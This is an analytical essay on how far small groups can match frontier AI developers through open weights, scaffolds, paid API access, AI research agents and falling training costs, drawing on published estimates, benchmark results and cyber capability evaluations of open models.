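The last builder in a chain can work without an account with the frontier developer and without collecting its models' outputs. The developer can slow the first builder by closing accounts and blocking suspicious requests, but these measures don't affect weights that are already public.

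That builder does have to wait for someone to extract the frontier model's outputs, train a good open model with them and decide to publish it. The licence terms can also change between releases. Fergus first adapted a version of DeepFaune built on DINOv2, an image model that Meta distributed under a permissive licence. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, comes with restrictions that also apply to models built on it, and Fergus had to accept them to use the newer base.

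## What can be built with paid access alone

Developers seldom publish the weights of their best models, so most of the strongest models are available only by subscription or through an API. Besides training another model on the outputs, a customer can build software around such a model or use it to do AI research.

### Getting more out of a model without changing it

A language model takes in text and produces text. A scaffold controls what text goes in, what happens to the text that comes out, and whether to call the model again. Suppose someone asks which of two rivers carried more water last year. The scaffold sends the model the question, with instructions for using a search engine. If the model replies with a search request, the scaffold runs the search and puts the results into the model's next input. This repeats until the model writes an answer. People call a model an agent when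 it works in a loop like this, usually with tools for running code and editing files.

Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, define a compound AI system as at least one model plus other parts that handle data in ways the model didn't learn in training. They note that such a system can do a task better than the model alone, and can sometimes do a task the model couldn't do at all.

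A scaffold can also run the same question through a model many times, which helps if it has a good way of choosing among the answers. The simplest way is a majority vote. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time and its attempts are independent, a vote among five attempts is right 68% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 85%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote among five attempts lowers that to 32%. In practice, the same gaps in the model's knowledge affect all its attempts, so voting helps less than these figures suggest.

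Checking each answer can do more than voting, because the right answer doesn't have to be common. A model that solves a problem on only 1% of attempts will usually succeed at least once in 256, and a program that tests each attempt could pick out the success. But the check has to be very reliable. On average, about 2.6 of the 256 attempts will be right and 253 will be wrong, so a program that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. Scaffolds that rely on many attempts therefore work best on problems such as programming, where tests catch nearly all mistakes.

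### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to say which of these techniques helps most, because researchers usually test each one on a different benchmark. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the improvements into a common unit by asking how much extra training compute would have raised the score as much:

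compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute needed to train a model of the same kind that matches the improved score without the technique. If a model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores as well when using a search engine as a model trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP does without one, the search engine's compute-equivalent gain on that test is 5.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

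The table gives some of their results. The last column shows which techniques a customer can use without access to the weights.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer, as a multiple | Possible through an API alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the model a few solved examples | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 | Yes |
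| Asking the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 | Yes |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 | Yes |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 | Yes, if the group trains the second model itself |
| Training the model to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |

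Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5. A gain of 5 equals about 14 months of growth in frontier training compute. On this evidence, one person with a good scaffold could get results on a particular task that a bare model would need another year of scaling to match.

However, giving a model a calculator improves its arithmetic and little else, whereas extra training compute improves nearly everything it does. Davidson and colleagues therefore warn that improving one benchmark score as much as five times the training compute would doesn't make a technique as useful overall as that compute. They also have little confidence in any single estimate and say it is unclear how much the techniques can achieve together.

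The techniques that need no extra training make every answer more expensive. At $15 per million tokens, an answer of 10,000 tokens costs 15 cents, and a scaffold that multiplies the cost by 100 raises it to $15. Someone with one important question can easily afford that, but a service that answers a million questions a day could not afford the resulting $15 million a day.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and earlier, and developers have since trained several of the techniques into the models. Schiestle and Imbrie call this system-to-model innovation. For example, users once had to ask a model to reason step by step, but OpenAI trained o1 to do so unprompted. A customer who adds that instruction to a reasoning model today gains little.

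Schiestle and Imbrie welcome this process because it lets people outside the leading laboratories contribute to progress at the frontier. They want governments to protect small companies that build such systems and to give researchers access to models and the compute to run them. But their best-known examples are weak evidence that small groups make these contributions. DeepMind built AlphaGo, the Go program whose separate parts it later merged into a single network, and Google researchers developed step-by-step prompting.

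The leaders can also put any published scaffold around their own, better models. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, and that many techniques only start to work once a model is large enough. So scaffolds don't help the poorer side more than the richer one, which is the test Epoch AI applies to other ways of catching up.

### Nine days in the lead on ARC-AGI-2

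A contest in February 2026 shows how a small builder's scaffold compares with more recent models. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People can usually do this, but it was very difficult for language models when the benchmark came out in 2025.

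On 3 February a system by Johan Land took the lead on the benchmark run by the ARC Prize foundation, with 72.9%. His software sent each puzzle to models trained by other companies, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and combined their responses. The most expensive version of that model, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored about 54% on its own, according to ARC Prize, so Land's system had about two-fifths fewer failures. His system cost about $39 per task, compared with about $16 for GPT-5.2 Pro alone. Running it on 120 tasks would cost about $4,700, which a very small group could afford, though development would have cost extra.

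Other companies caught up almost immediately. Two days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored about 69% without Land's software, for less than $4 per task. On 12 February Google reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, at about $14 per task. Deep Think has Gemini follow several lines of reasoning in parallel, so Google was selling a technique broadly similar to Land's in its own product.

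The result is good evidence that a builder without his own model can beat every published system on a hard benchmark for a few thousand dollars, but weak evidence that he can get ahead of the frontier. Google must have had Deep Think running before it announced the score, so Land may never have been ahead of Google's internal systems.

The puzzles also suit scaffolds unusually well. Software can prompt a model to write its proposed rule as a short program, then run the program on the example pairs. A wrong rule will usually fail on at least one pair, so the software can easily reject it. Most work doesn't come with examples that expose mistakes this easily, so a scaffold's gain on these puzzles is weak evidence of how much it would add to a legal opinion or a plan for an experiment.

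### Whether research labour can replace experiments

A scaffold can only use the abilities of the models inside it. Making a better model takes research. A small group can pay existing models by the token to do the thinking, but how much this helps depends on whether more thinking can make up for running fewer experiments.

Economists often describe trade-offs like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use one for AI research:

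research output = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute available for research, L is the labour of people or AI systems, and γ is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1, so output is also 1. A group then gets 100 times as much labour but no more compute. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and output rises to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 2. If σ is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

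| Labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

The results in the first column are like those of a project in which researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments to finish. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. The limit on the speedup would be lower if labour had a smaller weight. Estimates put researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training a model. With that weight and σ at 0.5, unlimited labour would raise output by only half.

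Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay between 2014 and 2024. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded with much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the price of compute relative to pay across 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated σ at 2.58. On that estimate, hired AI researchers could make up for a great deal of missing compute.

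Their other model gives the opposite result. It assumes that researchers need experiments close to frontier scale, so each experiment uses more compute as leading models grow. The number of these experiments a company can run then matters, rather than its total compute. With this model, the estimate was −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

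The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute for each company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments almost constant, which they admit could badly distort the second estimate. If the true share was another constant, the elasticity would stay the same. But if the share changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

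A later estimate is very far from a third. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The two sources may define research compute differently. Still, a company would be unlikely to use so much compute on experiments if clever researchers could easily do without them. To learn more, the paper suggests asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

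Theoretical work on AI research often leaves this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models only how AI labour replaces human labour, and states that a shortage of experimental compute could hold back progress in ways the model doesn't describe.

A small group's prospects depend on how well small experiments predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers who can reliably extrapolate from experiments that use a thousandth of a frontier model's training compute. If the frontier model is Grok 4, a group with $1 million could run one such experiment, while a developer with as much research compute as Grok 4 took to train could run a thousand.

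There is also some evidence that small experiments miss the most useful improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better pre-training methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at frontier scale. A group that can test ideas only on small models may reject a method that would have improved a large one.

### What models can do as researchers

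All this assumes that a group can buy useful research labour. AI systems are already very good at research tasks with a clear measure of success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten expert programmers at speeding up the training of models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such models are small enough for almost any group to experiment on.

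Choosing what to investigate and noticing when an approach has failed are harder to test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used questions from two unpublished papers, so that no agent could have seen the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained to handle. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the API and separate credit for renting chips. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

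The agents could do all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up their findings. People stepped in mainly to fix one software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Most colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

But the graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, and then dropped them after small, inconclusive tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half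 of their API budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold, in case their own software had held the agents back. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test one properly. Its paper had most of the same faults.

The sample is small, with only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Even so, this is some of the most relevant evidence for a small group, because such a group could afford the budget. It suggests that a few thousand dollars is enough to use AI as a capable research engineer, but that a person still needs to choose the direction and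 decide when to change it.

The leading developers describe their own use of AI in similar terms. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that its agents do 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, that figure measures how much work OpenAI delegates to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

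Anthropic published its own measurements the same month. It rates tasks from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works entirely alone. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborates or leads in more than 90% of the work, but doesn't reach level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

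Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal documents. The company acknowledges that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic and OpenAI both benefit from looking advanced, and neither company's figures show how much AI's work speeds up the development of better models.

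Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate that effect by asking whether AI progress could keep speeding up without more people or compute, because each improved model helps produce the next. They measure ability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that a 1% improvement in the efficiency of training methods raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that research effort and efficiency grow at the same rate. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, that 0.065-point gain would have to make research more than 1% more productive, which is equivalent to about 15% for each full point.

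The best available figure is lower, at about a 9% gain in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. The 9% figure assumes that all of that gain came from those 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, which would make the true gain per point lower still.

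They call the calculation very rough and expect the return from better models to rise. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests it finds them increasingly useful. But the calculation describes companies with thousands of staff and enormous amounts of compute. If AI labour doesn't yet produce runaway progress at those companies, a small group that pays for access to the same models has little reason to expect it.

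### The developers' advantage in using their own models

Leading developers can also use these AI researchers, and in far greater numbers. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any given time. In the experiments with Opus 4.8, each agent used up to about $200 of API credit a day, while the one with GPT-5.6 Sol used close to $1,500. At those rates, $1 million would pay for between two and fourteen agents for a year, with nothing left over for experiments. Agents don't all do the same amount of work, and many of Anthropic's may have been doing minor jobs. But the gap is more than two-thousandfold, so only a very large error in the comparison would change the conclusion.

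If a small group had as many AI researchers as a developer, of the same quality, but a thousandth of the compute for experiments, it would still produce much less research. With equal weights on labour and compute, the CES formula gives the group 0.2% of the developer's research output if the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.5, and 27% if σ is 2.

The developer may have better researchers too. It can use a new model before selling it, and can sell a version that is worse at research than the one it keeps. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, partly because Anthropic had deliberately limited what Claude Fable 5 can do in frontier AI research. If a developer's internal model were five index points better than the one its customers could use, the 9% estimate implies that its research would be about 54% more productive.

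Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that leading laboratories' gains from using their own models were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. A small group is at a much larger disadvantage than the compute-poor laboratories in that comparison, because it can afford fewer agents and experiments.

Paid access helps small groups with the shortage of expertise, which Rethink Priorities found to be the largest obstacle after compute in attempts to replicate GPT-3. Agents that can set up machines, find faults and run hundreds of experiments now provide some of that expertise for a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently or improving the performance of existing ones. A small group can afford to experiment on many such problems.

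Improving a scaffold doesn't require a large training run, but it still requires someone with good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 the complete logs from their trial runs and asked it to improve their scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to fix the underlying problems.

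## Whether small groups get closer to the frontier over time

Training methods improve every year and chips usually get cheaper, so matching a model that only a few companies can afford to train today will eventually cost very little. But the leading developers benefit from the same methods and chips, and their budgets grow much faster than a small group's. Whether a small group gets closer to them depends on how fast each side improves, and on whether the group trains its own model or starts from someone else's.

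### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what such falling costs do to competition. A developer spends an amount of money i on training. Hardware turns the money into a number of operations b, and training methods turn the operations into performance p:

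b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues call the combined function "compute efficiency". It improves when chips get cheaper or methods get better, which has what they call an access effect and a performance effect. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, which benefits every developer, including the leaders.

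Suppose training a model with a new ability costs $100 million today, and compute efficiency triples every year for everybody. A company with $10 million will be able to train such a model after 2.1 years, and a group with $1 million after 4.2 years. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million can do training that would cost $10 billion today. The small group now has the ability, but the leader can still do a hundred times as much training and has probably reached several newer abilities.

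If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the group would need only 2.6 years to reach the leader's current level, but the leader would still be a hundredfold ahead by then. The lag in years can therefore shrink without the difference in ability getting any smaller.

Pilz and colleagues start with a basic model in which budgets stay constant, everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and developers can use only AI models they trained themselves. They then relax each assumption. Leaders increase their spending and keep some of their methods secret, both of which put small groups further behind. But small groups can also use AI models that others trained, which helps them enormously.

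Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the access effect spreads abilities even if the leaders never share a model, because others can eventually afford to train their own. They call the time before this happens the critical period. In that time, governments can learn what the new models can do, and the leaders can use them to build defences, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Defences help less where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biotechnology.

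### When a ceiling would let small groups catch up

The leaders keep their advantage only as long as better performance is possible and useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer can barely improve them. And if a voice-controlled device needs to recognise only twenty commands, a model that understands rare words is no better for the job. Once the leaders reach either limit, cheaper training lets everyone else catch up.

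Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will have much the same effect on language models in general. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, can't fall below a certain floor because text is partly unpredictable, and each further reduction takes much more compute than the last. They conclude that a leader will eventually have little left to gain, while a model with a small fixed budget will keep improving as methods and chips do. In their simulation, a model whose compute grows 3.6-fold a year pulls ahead of one with a $1,000 budget for about five years, and then the gap steadily narrows, according to Murray's *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*.

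As a simplified example of how this can happen, suppose each hundredfold increase in effective compute halves the part of the loss that training can remove. A leader and a follower start with the same effective compute, and better methods triple it for both every year, but only the leader also uses more compute, 3.6 times as much each year.

| Year | Follower's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap in loss | Follower's lag |
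|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 1.1 years |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 5.4 years |
| 20 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 10.8 years |

The gap in loss between the two developers peaks around the fourth year and then almost disappears. But the follower's lag, meaning how long after the leader it reaches the same loss, grows the whole time.

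The dispute is about which measure matters. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to think that differences in loss reflect important differences in ability. But on long tasks, small differences in reliability add up. A model that gets 99% of steps right finishes a hundred-step task 37% of the time, compared with 90% for a model that gets 99.9% right. On a thousand-step task, the first model almost never succeeds and the second still succeeds 37% of the time. If both models make one-tenth as many errors, their success rates on the hundred-step task rise to 90% and 99%, but the gap is wide again on tasks with ten thousand steps. The gap on a fixed task shrinks because success can't exceed 100%, but developers can always try longer tasks.

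Pilz and colleagues add that a tiny advantage can matter a lot in direct competition, such as trading shares or arguing a court case. Leaders may also keep their customers after losing their technical lead, because those customers have built their work around the leaders' products.

The evidence so far doesn't show a ceiling on general ability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen steadily, by 14 points a year. Ceilings are a good reason to expect small groups to catch up on particular jobs, but expecting them to catch up in general ability for the same reason is still speculative.

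### How long a group would need to train a frontier model alone

Consider a group that uses other people's published methods but trains its model from scratch with $1 million of compute. If its compute stays constant while methods improve, the time it needs to match a given model is:

years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly improvement in methods)

At $2 an hour for an H100, $1 million buys about 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 700 times as much. At $3 an hour, the ratio rises to over 1,000, which adds only two to five months to the results below.

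Grok 4 is an imperfect target because xAI seems to have used compute inefficiently. According to Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 came out a month later and scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the compute, although Epoch labels both compute estimates speculative. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If it kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, the gap would have reached about 5,000-fold fifteen months later. The table covers all three cases.

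| Target | Compute gap | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year | 16-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94 | 4.1 years | 2.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Grok 4 | 700 | 6.0 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| A late-2026 model, if compute grew fivefold a year after Grok 4 | 5,000 | 7.8 years | 4.8 years | 3.1 years |

Threefold is close to the older estimates. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, takes the threefold figure from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead uses measurements by the research organisation METR of how long a task AI systems can complete, and estimates 3.5-fold. This estimate also covers improvements made after pre-training, but its calculation of how much extra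 compute helps is based on only two families of open models.

The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models on one scale of ability and separates the effects of better methods and more compute. Multiplying compute by 2.72 raises ability by 0.168 units, while a year of better methods raises it by 0.297 units with compute unchanged. A year of better methods therefore raises ability as much as multiplying compute by about 6 (2.72^1.77, where 1.77 is 0.297 ÷ 0.168). The yearly gain of 0.297 units is the performance effect, and the sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level is the access effect.

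That estimate is very uncertain. Different ways of calculating it give results from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. When the analysis covers only the models with the best methods, the central estimate rises to ninefold, with a range of threefold to 40-fold. Sixteenfold is a deliberately fast case within both ranges. At 50-fold a year, the group would match Grok 4 in 1.7 years, and with no improvement it never would.

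All these figures assume that the methods become known. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Methods still become public eventually, but if each improvement reaches outsiders a year late, the group needs a year longer in every cell of the table.

The calculation also assumes that the whole million pays for one successful run. If half goes to experiments, the compute gap doubles, which adds about seven and a half months at threefold improvement a year. The measured rates also probably include some gains from reusing stronger models. A model trained on a stronger model's outputs scores better for the same compute, and that gain appears in these estimates as better methods. A group working entirely alone wouldn't get that part of the improvement.

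Past progress was also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from older networks called LSTMs to Transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Large training runs also gained much more than small ones. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from better algorithms, compared with an estimate of 22,000-fold over a decade for language models as a whole. A $1 million run is 70 million times larger, so the group would gain far more than 20-fold. But its wait could be much shorter or longer than the table suggests, depending on whether someone makes another discovery as important as the Transformer.

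A group that owns a few chips might hope to compensate by training for years. This doesn't help much, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods will finish first. Rahman uses a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of chip efficiency + growth rate of methods + growth rate of spending)

The formula uses continuous rates, so threefold growth a year counts as ln 3, or 1.1. With chips improving 1.37-fold a year, methods improving threefold and spending growing 3.5-fold, the limit is about 4.5 months. For a group whose spending doesn't grow, it is 8.5 months.

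### How long it takes with someone else's model

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. On 27 January 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores slightly higher on Epoch's index (148.2 against 147.4, with a wide margin of error on both). A small group could therefore download a model at Grok 4's level after less than seven months, when training one alone would take it between two and six years. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $8 million of H100 time at $2 an hour, so even the efficient version was beyond a small group's budget.

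Epoch has found that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026, and about 8 index points below them. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The change is small and may not mean that open models are falling further behind. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to advance 8 points, which doesn't match the four-month lag well. Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag in general ability.

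Other sources give similar results:

- On a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.
- In September, open models were about seven months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

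The lag between open and closed models shortened considerably between 2023 and 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1 appeared only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it didn't fully catch up. The general measures show no clear further improvement since 2025.

Some evidence does point to a shorter lag in computer security. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as analysing unfamiliar programs or finding flaws in websites. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

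AISI also ran the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier itself. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. The simulations also lack defenders and some of the protections of real networks.

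AISI concludes that open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. But the comparison covers progress only up to February 2026, so it doesn't show how quickly open models will match the advances made in April by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest AISI had seen. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest American models. By October, Epoch put the lag for GLM-5.3, the next version, at six to seven months on its own cyber index. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so this doesn't prove that the lag has grown again, but it makes AISI's downward trend less certain.

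A model that is half a year behind can still be very capable. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. This cost about $1,000 per release, well within a small group's budget.

The lag is longer for open models small enough to run on a single chip at home. An Epoch analysis from August 2025, which the Longterm Wiki reproduces, compared frontier models with open ones that fit on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming chip that cost less than $2,500. The smaller models were six to twelve months behind. Epoch warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks.

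A more recent example from the index is Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 18 of the chip's 32 gigabytes. The model came out in February 2026 and scored 144.9, about the same as the leading model of March 2025. That is a lag of 11 months, but the uncertainty in the score could shift the lag by several months either way.

| How the group gets the ability | Lag behind the frontier |
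|---|---|
| Pays for access | None once the developer puts the model on sale |
| Downloads the best open-weight model | About 4 months on Epoch's general index, 4 to 7 on cyber tasks |
| Runs an open model on one gaming chip | 6 to 12 months |
| Trains a model at Grok 4's level alone with $1 million | 2.4 to 6 years |

The last row depends on the group's own budget, while the others depend mostly on decisions and spending by large companies. A group with $10,000 can download the same model on the same day as a group with $1 million. So these findings apply to what AI a truly small group can use, but the months in the middle rows don't measure its ability to train anything.

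### What could widen the gap

Rising frontier spending is the clearest threat to a group training alone. If the largest training runs keep growing at their recent rate and the group's budget stays the same, its compute gap grows fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a group with a 700-fold gap can now train a model about as good as the frontier was 2.4 years ago, but it will need six years to match today's frontier. The delay will be longer for each later frontier model.

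This growth could slow, but data centre construction shows little sign of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year.

A group that downloads open weights is also affected by the gap between the leaders and the companies that publish models. Many of these companies are Chinese. Epoch AI thinks they are unlikely to narrow the gap much over the next two or three years, because export controls limit their supply of chips and Chinese chip production is behind, while American companies are building data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the American lead may be growing. Epoch is much less sure about the longer run, because Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and China's own chips may eventually catch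 up.

Compute for reinforcement learning has grown even faster than total training compute. A group training a model from scratch would have to pay for this stage as well as for pre-training. If the group starts from published weights instead, it gets whatever reinforcement learning the original developer paid for. Reuse therefore becomes even more valuable as reinforcement learning costs rise.

Some abilities depend on how much a user can spend each time they run a model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark result has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year for frontier models. It also finds that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came only from models that cost more to run. A small group can soon afford to match a frontier result, but the newest results may cost more per question than it can spend.

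*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) extends the argument about diminishing returns to the compute used on each task. Performance tends to improve predictably as this compute increases, and then the gains shrink. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts and a program can check the answers. A user with a budget of 100 attempts succeeds 63% of the time, and one with a budget of 1,000 almost always succeeds. If both budgets rise tenfold, both users almost always succeed. The user with the larger budget then has no advantage on that problem, but can still work on ten times as many problems. Diminishing returns may therefore close the gap between two users on a single task, but not in the total amount they can do.

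For now, the cost of a single attempt rarely holds a small group back. AISI estimates that the longest runs in its simulated attack, at 100 million tokens each, cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks that GLM-5.2 and the comparable Claude model always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the Claude model $15.17. Open models were less capable but considerably cheaper, at least at their developers' advertised prices.

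The greatest risk to small groups is that companies stop publishing their best models. The lag would then grow by a month every month until someone published a better model. The leading companies may also pull ahead if their models speed up their research more than paid access speeds up outsiders' research.

### What could narrow it

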